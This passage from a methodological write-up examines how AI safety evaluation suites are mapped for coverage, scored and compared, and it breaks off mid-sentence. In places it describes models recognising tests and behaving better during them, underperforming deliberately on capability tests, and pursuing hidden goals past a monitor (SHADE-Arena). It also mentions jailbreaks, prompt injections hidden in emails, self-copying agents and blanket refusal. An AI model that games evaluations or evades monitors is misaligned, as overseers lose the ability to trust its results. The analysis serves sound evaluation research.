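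Researchers can also merge the categories that existing datasets use. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combined nine safety datasets into 19 categories, then reduced these to 15. The second step merged hate speech with discrimination because the two often occurred together. Such a merger can hide a gap, because a suite full of racist insults but with nothing on unfair hiring advice would count as covering the combined category. Translating the old labels directly into the new ones caused mismatches, so the researchers relabelled every conversation by a vote among several language models, and human experts settled the disputed cases.

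A coverage map can classify evaluations by more than risk. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), an early map, also recorded whether each evaluation concerned text, images, audio or video, and whether it examined the model's capabilities, its interaction with people or its wider effects. Recording the medium can reveal that a suite tests for violent text but never for violent video.

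### Labelling the tests

Labelling whole benchmarks takes much less work than labelling individual questions. Li and colleagues needed 400 decisions to label 40 benchmarks for AI agents against ten risks. Labelling the 194,955 questions in *Bench-2-CoP* against 22 categories required almost 4.3 million, which is why a language model made nearly all of them.

Labelling each benchmark as a whole takes less work, but it relies heavily on what the benchmark is supposed to test, so it can miss items that touch on something else. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025), which labelled 129 datasets this way, warns that a count of zero for a category doesn't mean that no dataset contains such prompts. Labelling each item can find these prompts, but it produces large counts that are easy to mistake for thorough testing.

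Human labellers also disagree. For that survey, two researchers independently labelled every dataset on six features, and they agreed on all six for 62 of the 129 datasets. Their agreement on each feature may still have been fairly high, since about 89% agreement per feature would produce this result if disagreements on different features were unrelated. Even so, the two researchers would have published different entries for about half of the datasets. On one feature, the purpose of the prompts, they disagreed mainly about broad collections that serve several purposes. In a safety suite, a broad benchmark, such as E1 in the invented suite, also fills the most cells.

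Raw agreement can be misleading because most cells in a coverage matrix are empty. Suppose that two people each mark 10% of cells at random. They will agree on 82% of them by pure chance, mostly because both left the same cells blank. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two people agree on 91% of cells, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, so their agreement is much weaker than the 91% makes it look.

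In Li and colleagues' paper, one author assigned the initial labels, and three language models then checked them for mistakes. The models suggested no change to 99.1% of the cells in the full matrix, which also included five related resources. But they were reviewing finished labels, and both people and models tend to accept an existing answer. Li and colleagues say that the figure likely overstates reliability. A second person labelling a blank matrix would have provided better evidence.

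Then there is the question of partial matches. Li and colleagues called a risk a benchmark's primary focus only if testing it was an explicit aim, and called coverage secondary if some test cases touched on the risk without that aim. Reuel and colleagues used a finer scale for reports about models:

- 0 if the report has no evaluation of the topic
- 1 for a vague statement, such as that the model "can exhibit" a problem
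- 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method
- 3 for enough detail to understand the result.

In a yes-or-no matrix, a 1 might well get the same mark as a 3. On this scale, 186 reports that developers published with their models averaged 0.77, while outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of that difference arises because Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for evaluations of these topics, so they would rarely have included a study with nothing to report. This selection doesn't affect the developers' low average. Only about 8% of the developers' reports mentioned data and moderation labour at all.

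### What *Bench-2-CoP* counted

*Bench-2-CoP* (August 2025) used the EU code's more detailed list of 13 capabilities (things a model can do) and nine propensities (things it tends to do). The researchers searched public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google for the benchmarks these companies reported, chose five, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of 2,500 expert-written questions. They left out tests of pure coding or mathematics.

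Human experts and three language models labelled the same sample of 597 questions. Gemini-2.5-Flash agreed most closely with the experts, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, so the researchers used it to label the whole collection. A question could receive several labels.

On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's questions tested the tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact), and 31.2% tested whether the model performs reliably. These averages give each benchmark equal weight, so the 790 questions of TruthfulQA count as much as the 115,700 of MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects. When the questions are pooled, the shares are about 54% and 19%. The two categories overlap, so their shares can't be added together.

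The model found only 31 questions on cyberattacks and 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It found none in five categories: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, collusion between AI systems, and conflict between them.

### Do the zeros hold up?

The makeup of the collection helps explain the zeros. MMLU supplies 59% of the questions, and the bias benchmark BBQ supplies 30%. Most of the rest test reasoning, common sense or expert knowledge. School and university exam questions, like those in MMLU, aren't designed to test whether a model can escape its supervisors. The large figure for hallucination is mostly a by-product of MMLU's factual questions, because the study counted wrong answers to them as possible hallucinations.

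The selection of six also left out at least one relevant test, SecureBio, which the study credits to OpenAI and Anthropic in its own table of benchmarks that companies use. Including it would presumably have raised the count of 17 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

The MMLU total of 115,700 questions is also odd, because the original paper, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), reports only 15,908. The rest are probably the 99,842 "auxiliary" training questions that come with the benchmark, which are listed on TensorFlow's *hendrycks_test* dataset page. The two figures add up to almost exactly 115,700. If so, about half of the whole collection consists of questions that developers don't use to score models. Removing them couldn't turn a zero into a positive number, but it could change the percentages and shrink some of the already small counts.

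The check against human labels is also weakest for rare categories, where the result matters most. A category with a few dozen questions among 194,955 would most likely not appear in a sample of 597. The sample is therefore evidence that the language model can identify questions about bias, but not that it can identify questions about evading oversight. Across all capabilities, the model found 76% of the labels that the experts had assigned. If this rate also applied to evading oversight, and the model's errors were independent, the chance of it missing all of five such questions would be less than 1 in 1,000. That is reassuring, but neither assumption has been tested.

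The model appears to have labelled some questions in blocks. Of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, it assigned 1,852 to hallucination, 1,852 to the tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and 1,855 to unreliability. These near-identical counts seem to reflect the model's labelling more than the questions themselves. The experts had checked only 30 of the benchmark's questions.

The zeros are probably still right, because the six benchmarks almost certainly contain little or nothing about these dangers. But tests for them did exist elsewhere. Li and colleagues list six other benchmarks that focus on autonomy and control. One is RepliBench, published in 2025, whose 86 tasks test whether an agent could copy itself to other computers. Another, SHADE-Arena, gives agents a hidden harmful goal and checks whether they can pursue it without a monitor noticing.

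Coverage of the same law also depends on which benchmarks are collected. Emmerson and colleagues selected public benchmarks that they thought gave the clearest evidence for each of the EU's four risks. All four risks have some coverage, but the amounts are uneven. Of the 12,039 answers that both of their grading models scored, 6,605 concerned manipulation and 550 concerned loss of control. Fixed rules graded some other answers, so these aren't the shares of the whole index.

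*Bench-2-CoP* acknowledges that its collection isn't exhaustive and that companies also use specialised outside testers. It set out to compare what the EU code calls for with the benchmarks that companies publicly cited. Its finding seems right for those benchmarks in 2025, but it poorly describes a 2026 system card, in which a developer may devote a whole chapter to automated AI research.

### Forty benchmarks for AI agents

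Li and colleagues started their map from tests designed for safety. They searched for benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026 that test agents that can use tools or act in some other way. They excluded benchmarks that test only for harmful text, so BBQ doesn't appear.

| Risk | Benchmarks with this as a primary focus |
|---|---|
| Several agents interacting, such as by colluding | 9 |
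| Corrupted or lost memory | 7 |
| Autonomy and loss of human control | 6 |
| Privacy | 6 |
| Prompt injection | 5 |
| Misuse of tools | 5 |
| Harmful tasks that a user requests | 4 |
| Pursuing a goal in unintended ways | 4 |
| Harm to the agent's surroundings | 3 |
| Robustness | 0 |

The numbers add up to 49 because some of the 40 benchmarks have more than one primary focus. The numbers describe the benchmarks that developers could choose from, and no developer runs them all. A developer that ran three of the benchmarks on interacting agents might cover only one of the ten risks.

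Counting the benchmarks for each risk helps to find neglected topics. The clearest example is robustness to changes such as a reworded task. The benchmarks that touch on it were built mainly for other purposes, and none systematically tests how an early mistake spreads through a long plan. The counts are less useful for comparing how well risks are tested. Nine benchmarks cover interacting agents, three times as many as cover harm to an agent's surroundings, but this may be because researchers found the topic more interesting or easier to study.

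Later work by Emmerson and colleagues suggests this gap matters. They reworded each test item in several ways, placed it in a work setting simulated in text, and compared a model's average score with its score when only its worst answer to each item counted. For 18 models, the second score was 14 to 37 points lower. Some of that difference would appear even if wording had no effect, because the worst of several noisy results is always lower than their average. Because the setting was only simulated in text, the index also doesn't fully replace the missing benchmark for agents that act.

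Well-filled rows also have gaps. Six of the seven memory benchmarks focus on memory and stored data, and all six involve attacks, such as planting false information in an agent's records. None of the seven tests a more ordinary failure, in which an agent's software summarises a working record that has grown too long and drops an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues cite real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions. All three benchmarks on harm to an agent's surroundings concern physical hazards to robots' users or homes, so they leave out damage to digital services. Most of the 40 benchmarks also run in simplified environments, which affects how strongly each mark supports a claim of coverage.

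### Grouping test items by their text

Researchers can use a program to group similar test items, rather than start from a list. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) did this for five open safety benchmarks, including AILuminate, in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*.

They calculated that they needed 1,635 prompts from each benchmark, or 8,175 in total. An embedding model turned each prompt into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for prompts of similar meaning. UMAP then reduced each list to a position on a flat map, keeping similar lists close together as far as possible. Finally, k-means grouped the prompts by repeatedly assigning each one to the nearest group centre and recalculating the centres.

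To measure how clearly the groups separate, Bennion and colleagues used the silhouette score. For each prompt, it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to other prompts in the same group and b is the average distance to prompts in the nearest other group. The score runs from −1 to 1. A prompt with a = 5.3 and b = 10 scores 0.47, which is close to the average of 0.470 that the researchers obtained. So the groups are real enough to see but have blurred edges.

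The silhouette score was highest with six groups, but another common method suggested five. Bennion and colleagues chose six, partly because an existing list of harms had led them to expect more categories. In the last step, GPT-4 named the groups from a few example prompts, using labels from the same list, such as privacy, self-harm and criminal planning.

The map showed that GretelAI, one of the five benchmarks, concentrates on privacy, while WildGuardMix concentrates on self-harm. This can help someone who has one of them decide whether to add the other. But these two benchmarks also have by far the longest prompts, with medians of over 700 characters, compared with 55 to 136 for the other three. The program may therefore have grouped some prompts by length or style as well as by subject, a problem Bennion and colleagues acknowledge.

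Similar wording is decent evidence that two items concern the same topic, but much weaker evidence that they test the same thing. Two benchmarks could both include a question about how to pick a lock, one to test whether a model helps a burglar and the other to test whether it needlessly refuses someone who is locked out. Comparing the text would group them together, even though a refusal would pass the first test and fail the second. In a prompt injection test, the user's request may be only "summarise my inbox", with the attack hidden in one of the emails. A program that reads only the request would classify the test as office work.

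Grouping items by their text also can't reveal a risk that every benchmark misses. It can show that one benchmark has nothing on a topic where another has hundreds of items. But if no benchmark tests whether a model undermines oversight, there is no text to group, and the gap doesn't appear on the map. A list of risks can reveal a missing test for any risk that somebody thought to write down. Grouping by text is probably best as a supplement, to find topics that the list overlooked but some benchmark includes.

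### Catalogues and coverage audits

A researcher has to find the tests before mapping their coverage. Yu and colleagues labelled safety benchmarks until new batches stopped showing new patterns, after about 160, and then continued to 210 to make sure. This is a sensible way to describe common practice, but it is less safe for finding gaps. If one benchmark in 200 tests a certain risk, a further 50 chosen at random would miss it 78% of the time.

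AISafetyBenchExplorer, a catalogue by Solanke, makes the search easier. It lists 195 benchmarks, with details such as task type, size, languages and licence. A separate sheet describes each metric, including its formula and how it differs from the usual definition. These descriptions matter because three benchmarks in the catalogue report a "safety score", and each defines it differently.

The catalogue doesn't determine whether a particular suite is good enough. Solanke recommends a coverage audit for any suite used to support a claim about releasing a model. The audit would check whether the tests concentrate on one language, are still maintained, repeatedly test for the same kind of failure, and use compatible metrics.

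The check on language could change a coverage figure a lot. Of the 195 benchmarks, 165 are in English only. Suppose that all four evaluations in the invented suite are in English and the developer plans to release its model in English and Spanish. If the developer lists each risk once per language, there are 12 cells instead of six, and coverage falls from 5/6 to 5/12, or about 42%. The audit shows that the developer doesn't know how the model handles a request for self-harm advice in Spanish, although it adds no information about how the model behaves.

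Maintenance matters for a similar reason. Of the benchmarks, 137 had stale code repositories. An old benchmark can still be useful, but one that no longer runs shouldn't count as a test in a suite.

### The same tests with different cells

A developer can raise its coverage figure by dropping a risk from the list, or change it by dividing the same risks differently, as in the example with two languages. The following table shows several such divisions for the invented suite, whose only blind cell is undermining oversight.

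| How the developer draws the list | Cells | Tested | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Splits hate speech into five target groups, all of which E1 tests | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Splits undermining oversight into hiding actions, resisting shutdown and self-copying | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| Merges hate speech and self-harm advice into "harmful content" | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Merges cyberattack help and undermining oversight into "security risks" | 5 | 5 | 100% |

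If a suite tests c of n cells, splitting one tested cell into k tested parts changes coverage from c/n to (c + k − 1)/(n + k − 1), which is higher unless coverage was already complete. Splitting an untested cell into k untested parts lowers coverage to c/(n + k − 1). A developer could therefore raise its coverage figure by dividing the risks it tests into many cells and the risks it doesn't test into few. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because people naturally make finer distinctions in subjects they have worked on.

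In *Bench-2-CoP*, for example, the questions touch 17 of the 22 detailed categories (77%). The paper also groups the categories under the EU's four main risks, and every risk has some questions, so a yes-or-no matrix would show 100% coverage. Loss of control has 844 questions, but 813 of them come from the category on misalignment with human values. Most of those come from philosophy exams and test knowledge of ethical theories, so a model could answer them correctly and still resist being switched off.

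How questions are grouped can matter even more than the number of cells. The study reports that about 88% of its questions bear on harmful manipulation, because it counts questions on hallucination and bias towards that risk. With the same questions and labels, the share would be 0.3% if only the category for manipulating, persuading or deceiving people counted. The narrower reading seems closer to what most people would mean by a test of manipulation, though false information can also be used to manipulate people.

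Some lists of risks have several levels of detail. *SafetyFlow* (2025) describes a benchmark of 23,446 prompts that AI agents assembled. It divides risks into seven broad dimensions, 51 categories and 265 subcategories. If a suite has no tests in one of the seven dimensions and its developer adds a test for a single subcategory there, coverage rises by 14 percentage points at the broadest level, by two at the middle level and by 0.4 at the most detailed. Some of the categories also overlap, so one test could count towards two that describe nearly the same danger.

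A list with hundreds of cells is hard to label consistently and impossible for any suite to fill, while a list with four is easy to fill with tests that barely address the subject. A developer can limit these problems by settling on the list before it looks at its tests, preferably using one that somebody else wrote, and by publishing coverage at two levels of detail. It should also name every blind cell in words, because redrawing the list can raise coverage from 83% to 100% even if the suite still has no test of whether the model resists shutdown.

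## Does a tested risk count as covered?

In a coverage matrix, a risk gets the same tick whether experts spent a week attacking the model or someone asked it ten blunt questions. A more informative matrix would replace each tick with the evaluation's detection probability, its chance of revealing a problem that exists.

An evaluation may measure an ability that only resembles the dangerous one. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives the example of a model that can spot errors testers inserted into published lab protocols. That ability is not direct evidence that the model can help someone work out why a real experiment failed.

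Suppose a model fails in a share f of the relevant uses, and a tester runs n independent trials. The detection probability is

D = 1 − (1 − f × r × s)ⁿ

where s is the chance that the scoring notices a failure, and r is how often the failure appears in the test compared with real use. If the test makes failures half as common as they are in real use, r is 0.5. If the testers push harder than ordinary users do, r can be above 1.

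With a failure rate of 1% and a perfect test (r = s = 1), 300 trials reveal the problem 95% of the time, but 30 trials reveal it only 26% of the time. If the test conditions halve the failure rate and the scoring misses a fifth of failures, 300 trials reveal it only 70% of the time.

The invented suite might look like this for problems that appear in 1% of relevant uses:

| | Hate speech | Self-harm advice | Privacy leaks | Cyberattack help | Bioweapon help | Undermining oversight |
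|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | | 0.3 | | |
| E2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | | | | |
| E3 | | | 0.6 | | | |
| E4 | | | | | 0.1 | |

Counting ticks gave 83% coverage, but the average detection probability across the six cells is only 45%, using the better test where two share a cell. E4 gets only 0.1 because all its requests are blunt. For real suites, nobody knows most of these probabilities, but even a rough estimate is more useful than a tick because a colleague who thinks 0.1 is too generous can argue with it.

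### What a clean result rules out

If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, the failure rate could still be about 1% after 300 trials without a failure. If a model receives a million such requests a day, that result is consistent with anything from zero to about 10,000 failures a day.

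Most of a model's uses have nothing to do with any particular danger. If one request in 10,000 concerns pathogens, a million uses a day include 100 relevant ones, and the bound is one failure a day. With a million relevant uses a day, a tester would need three million clean trials to get the bound that low. Automated tests can sometimes approach such numbers, but expert red-teaming can't. If OpenAI's simulation of 54,000 coding tasks had found no cases of some behaviour, the bound would have been about 56 per million tasks.

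The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 300 trials are 100 rewordings of each of three scenarios, and the model treats all rewordings of a scenario alike. The tester then has only three independent trials, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 63%. Most real tests probably fall between these extremes.

Attackers cause a further difficulty because they don't choose their requests at random. Someone who can make 300 independent attempts against a 1% failure rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A failure rate that sounds low may therefore offer little protection against a danger that needs only one success.

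### Settings, effort and scoring

More trials don't help much if the test conditions hide the problem. Li and colleagues found that models behave unsafely more often in benchmarks with realistic environments than in simpler ones that test similar risks. The benchmarks also differ in their tasks, so realism may not fully explain the difference.

Realistic tests can take a long time to set up. ToolEmu, one of the 40 benchmarks for AI agents in that survey, has GPT-4 imitate the software tools that an agent uses. This takes about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours to set up real tools in isolation. Human reviewers confirmed 68.8% of the failures it found as real-world risks, so almost a third were false alarms. The false alarm rate doesn't measure how many real failures the imitation missed, which is what a detection probability depends on.

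Tests are also less likely to detect a behaviour when testers make only weak attempts to elicit it. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, GPT-4o completed 48–55% of the tasks when testers simply asked. With a general-purpose jailbreak, it completed 73%, and its refusal rate fell from 49% to 14%.

In tests of dangerous capabilities, a refusal can make a model look weaker than it is. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article, Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions from the testing firm Vals AI. Another firm, Artificial Analysis, found that an older model answered in Fable 5's place on roughly 8% of tasks. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure, but neither set shows how much Fable 5 knows about biology.

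In a passage from its GPT-6 Astra card quoted in *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, OpenAI says it counts refusals as successes in such tests to get a conservative upper bound. The rule is sensible for a safety decision, but it makes scores harder to compare. The few large jumps in Astra's biology results are probably artefacts of this adjustment, according to the post.

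Scoring can fail too. Many evaluations use a language model as the judge, and Li and colleagues list several known biases. Judges are inconsistent about 40% of the time when the order of the answers changes, and they inflate the scores of long answers by about 15%. If a judge detects 60% of failures, the bound after 300 clean trials rises only from 1% to about 1.7%. But one study found language models inadequate for detecting collusion between agents. If the judge can't detect a type of failure, s is zero and more trials won't help.

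A test can also record a pass for the wrong reason. WASP, a benchmark of web agents, found that prompt injections at least partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often lacked the skill to finish what the attacker wanted. WASP calls this "security by incompetence". A test that counted only completed attacks would give these agents a good score, and a more capable model might lose that protection.

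### Many tests with the same limits

A developer might hope that several tests of one risk make up for each other's faults. This works only if the faults differ, and Li and colleagues found that the 40 agent benchmarks use rather similar methods:

| Feature | Most common choice | Other choices |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Sandboxed (34) | Containerised (4), live (1), imitated by a language model (1) |
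| Agent's abilities | A fixed set of tools (26) | Open tools (7), long-term planning with memory (6), text only (1) |
| Scoring | Fixed rules (28) | Language model (7), mixed (4), human-written rubrics (1) |
| What the test judges | A single action (16) | A pattern (11), an outcome (10), a disposition (3) |
| Usefulness | Not measured (24) | Separate score (12), joint score (3), tests for needless refusals (1) |

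A sandboxed benchmark runs in an isolated and usually simplified environment, while a containerised one lets the agent use real software in isolation. Of the 40 benchmarks, 34 are sandboxed and 26 give the agent a fixed set of tools, so at least 20 do both. A developer could run all of these without learning how a model behaves when it can install software or write its own tools.

The 24 benchmarks that report only safety can't distinguish a careful agent from one that refuses everything. Only three test dispositions, which are underlying tendencies such as a readiness to scheme given the opportunity. Undermining oversight, the invented suite's blind cell, depends heavily on such tendencies.

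The prompt injection benchmarks are the most uniform group. Nearly all hide the attack in material that the agent reads, and most check only whether the agent took a specific forbidden action. Five ticks in the prompt injection column therefore provide less evidence than five ticks from tests that work in different ways.

In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) offer a checklist for finding such faults. They read the documentation of 26 popular benchmarks, many of them not about safety, and collected 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a decision, along with 196 remedies. The resulting score, BenchRisk, has five parts: whether results are correct, consistent, comprehensive, easy to understand and likely to stay valid over time.

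Each failure mode starts with a likelihood of 1 and a rating for how badly it would damage the benchmark. Its risk is the likelihood times the rating, and a benchmark earns points for lowering that risk. For example, developers can tune a model to a test that they can run as often as they like, a failure mode rated 0.8. Restricting access cuts its likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark earns 0.56 points.

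Of the 26 benchmarks, 24 scored 28 or less out of 100 for staying valid over time. Most came from academics, who publish their test data so that others can reproduce the results, but developers can then train on that data. A suite built from such benchmarks could become unreliable in many cells at once. Sixteen benchmarks also had no measures to address a task definition too broad for the test to cover properly.

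The scores depend on judgement. When five of the researchers scored the bias benchmark BBQ independently, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 remedies, and their overall agreement was only moderate (multi-rater kappa of 0.53). AILuminate had the highest average score, 74, and at least one of the BenchRisk researchers helped create it. Because the scores rest on estimates of how much each remedy helps, a score of 74 doesn't mean a 74% probability of detection. The list of failure modes is probably more useful than the ranking.

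### What software testers learned about coverage

Software engineers have long judged tests by their coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during testing. A test can't reveal a bug in code that it never runs, but it can also run faulty code and still pass.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied how well a test suite's coverage predicts its ability to find faults. They drew random suites from the tests of five large Java programs, 1,000 per program at each size (3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on), for a total of 31,000. A tool then planted thousands of small faults in the programs, such as reversed conditions. For each suite, they measured the share of all planted faults it caught and the share it caught of those in the code it ran. The second figure resembles a detection probability.

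Across suites of different sizes, coverage correlated strongly with the share of all faults caught. The rank correlation was between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 would mean that the two always put suites in the same order. But larger suites have more coverage and also catch more faults. Among suites of equal size, the correlation was always lower and typically low to moderate. It fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero for one program, Joda Time, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for another, Apache POI.

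In a third program, suites with higher coverage caught a smaller share of the faults in the code they ran. Stricter definitions of coverage gave almost the same ranking of the suites, so they added little information. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding neglected parts of a program but should not be a target.

Holmes later co-wrote a paper criticising this method, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). It points out that real developers write tests to exercise the program, rather than picking a number of tests and drawing them at random, so both size and coverage grow. It then makes little sense to ask which of the two explains success, because holding one fixed removes much of the variation in the other.

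They also show that a correlation can look weak for purely mathematical reasons. If the outcome is whether a suite finds one particular fault, and 90% of suites find it, the correlation between that outcome and a normally distributed score can't exceed 0.58. This criticism applies mainly to other studies, since Inozemtseva and Holmes scored each suite on thousands of faults.

Chen and colleagues ran their own experiment with 231 real faults. They built suites by adding a test only if it increased coverage, and compared these with random suites of the same size. The suites built for coverage found more faults on average. But when the researchers reduced a suite that had found a fault to just enough tests to preserve full coverage, the reduced suite often missed the fault.

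In their data, the chance of detecting a fault also varies widely from one fault to another. In one case, 23 of 6,068 available tests could reveal the fault, so a random tenth of the tests would do so 91% of the time. About 30% of the faults had only one test that could reveal them, and a random tenth would include that test just 10% of the time.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because coverage is a reasonable guide to which test to add next but a poor measure of how good a finished suite is. It is probably an even worse measure for AI evaluations than for software tests, since a line of code is small and well defined, while "cyberattack help" is a huge category that can be marked as covered after one easy question.

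A better way to grade a suite is to plant faults and count how many it catches. In *Assessing Effectiveness of Test Suites*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that the share of planted faults caught was among the best measures of how well a suite detects real ones. However, planted faults made suites look over 20% more effective than real faults did. AI researchers can do something similar with "model organisms", which are models they train to have a known flaw. If a suite exposed the flaw in 12 of 20 such models, evaluators could estimate its detection probability for that kind of flaw at roughly 60%, but they should expect a lower rate for flaws that arise naturally.

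### When the model recognises the test

One flaw could make all of the invented suite's detection probabilities wrong. If a model can recognise tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves better during them, the hate speech, privacy and cyberattack results will all be too optimistic. A flaw that makes several evaluations fail at once is called a shared weakness.

Suppose the model has a problem in all five tested cells, with the detection probabilities in the table. If the misses are unrelated, the chance that the suite, excluding E2, finds nothing is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.5%. If the misses all have the same cause, the chance could be as high as 10%, because the other tests would miss whenever the best test does.

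Recognition also raises the upper bound that the rule of three gives for the failure rate. If a model recognises 270 of 300 trials as tests and behaves well in them regardless of how it would otherwise act, only the other 30 provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour. The bound is then about 10% instead of 1%.

Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when someone asks them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and tasks, 413 from evaluations and the rest from real use. A model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best. None of the 12 is among the strongest models at the end of 2026, so current ones may well do better.

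A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so researchers also look for suspicions that models voice in their written reasoning. The rates vary enormously:

- Forkast, a news site, reported in September 2026 that Apollo Research had found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.
- In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models that control robots, suspicion appeared in 19% of hazardous tasks with a single exchange and 6% of those in which the model kept acting on new camera images. Most cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.
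- *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which tested whether models exploit loopholes in their tasks, found an extremely low rate.

These figures are minimums, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. They may also become harder to obtain. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, and that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests show.

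Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less clear. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because an obviously dangerous task could prompt both suspicion and caution. In one episode, a model reasoned that it might be expected to refuse, decided that it was probably expected to do the task, and went ahead.

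Experiments that manipulate awareness also give conflicting results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who inserted statements of awareness into the reasoning of open-weight models and found little effect on their answers. Aranguri and Bloom, however, found that voiced awareness made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often. In another study, training models on documents that described how evaluations work made them score as safer, even though the models never mentioned being tested. That result is the most worrying of the three, because checking a model's written reasoning would not have revealed the problem.

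The bias can also go the other way. A model may act recklessly because it assumes that nothing in a simulation is real, which makes it look worse than it is. It may also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which could hide the abilities a capability threshold is meant to catch.

According to Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the model voices awareness of being tested significantly more than earlier models did, but the effects on its behaviour have been modest so far. That is reassuring about the average test, but some evaluators have judged the problem serious enough to discard results. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for not reporting Claude Haiku 4.5's full results on a set of extreme scenarios, such as blackmail. The model often voiced awareness, and the set consisted of many variants of only three scenarios, so Anthropic suspected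 that the model had silently recognised the rest as tests. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator also declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

Developers can partly correct for a model's awareness that it is being tested. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. Outside evaluators usually can't adjust a model's internals, but they can measure how recognisable their tests are. *EvalDetectBench* recommends reporting this alongside the safety results. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes an audit that would narrow what evaluators claim when a model may have recognised the test.

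A developer worried that its model can tell when it is being tested gains little from another artificial scenario in the same style, even if it fills an empty cell. Monitoring the model's real work inside the company would be a better addition because the model has less reason to think it is being tested, though rare problems may not come up.

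## How can overlap between evaluations be measured from scores?

A detection probability describes one evaluation, so it can't show whether a second would add anything. To find out, a researcher can run many models, called the model population, through the same evaluations and put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each evaluation. If the scores in two columns rise and fall together across models, either evaluation alone shows nearly the same differences between the models.

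This method needs scores, whereas a coverage matrix needs only a description of each test. It also works only when models' scores differ, which is a serious limit for safety tests.

### Comparing tests in pairs

The usual measure is the correlation coefficient. If x and y are the scores of the same models on two tests, it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the average scores. Researchers often replace each score with the model's rank before they calculate it, which gives Spearman's rank correlation. An easy test and a hard one then correlate perfectly as long as they put the models in the same order.

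Navasardyan and Davtyan correlated the scores of 51 models between each pair of 12 benchmarks of spatial and robotic reasoning. All 66 correlations were positive, with an average of 0.49, but only two exceeded 0.8. EmbSpatial and CV-Bench, which are near-duplicates with different labels, correlated at 0.88, and the two pointing benchmarks correlated at 0.86.

Such correlations are less precise when they are computed from few models. By the standard approximation, a correlation of 0.9 among 51 models has a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 0.94. Among ten models, the interval is 0.62 to 0.98, so a developer that has run its current suite on only ten of its own models can't tell from a correlation of 0.9 whether two tests are near-duplicates or only loosely related.

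### Predicting one test from all the others

A test might match no single other test and still be predictable from several of them together. To check this, Navasardyan and Davtyan left out one model at a time, used the remaining models to learn how a benchmark's score depends on the other 11, and predicted the missing score. They summarised the errors as

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

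A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The results ranged from 0.32 for RealWorldQA to 0.73 for Where2Place. For a typical benchmark in the suite, scores on the others could predict a little under half of the variation.

The two measures can disagree about the same test. If EmbSpatial's scores followed CV-Bench's in a straight line with a correlation of 0.88, CV-Bench alone would explain about 77% of the variation. In the prediction exercise, CV-Bench and ten other benchmarks together explained only 46%. One likely reason is that ranks ignore distances, so a model's unusually bad score barely affects the rank correlation but is hard to predict. Learning 11 weights from about 50 models also introduces errors. Someone who dropped EmbSpatial would probably still put the models in roughly the right order, but could badly misjudge how far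 behind the worst one is, which may be what matters in a safety test.

A low R² doesn't prove that a test measures something special, because noise has the same effect. If a test's reliability is the correlation it would have with a repeat of itself, then

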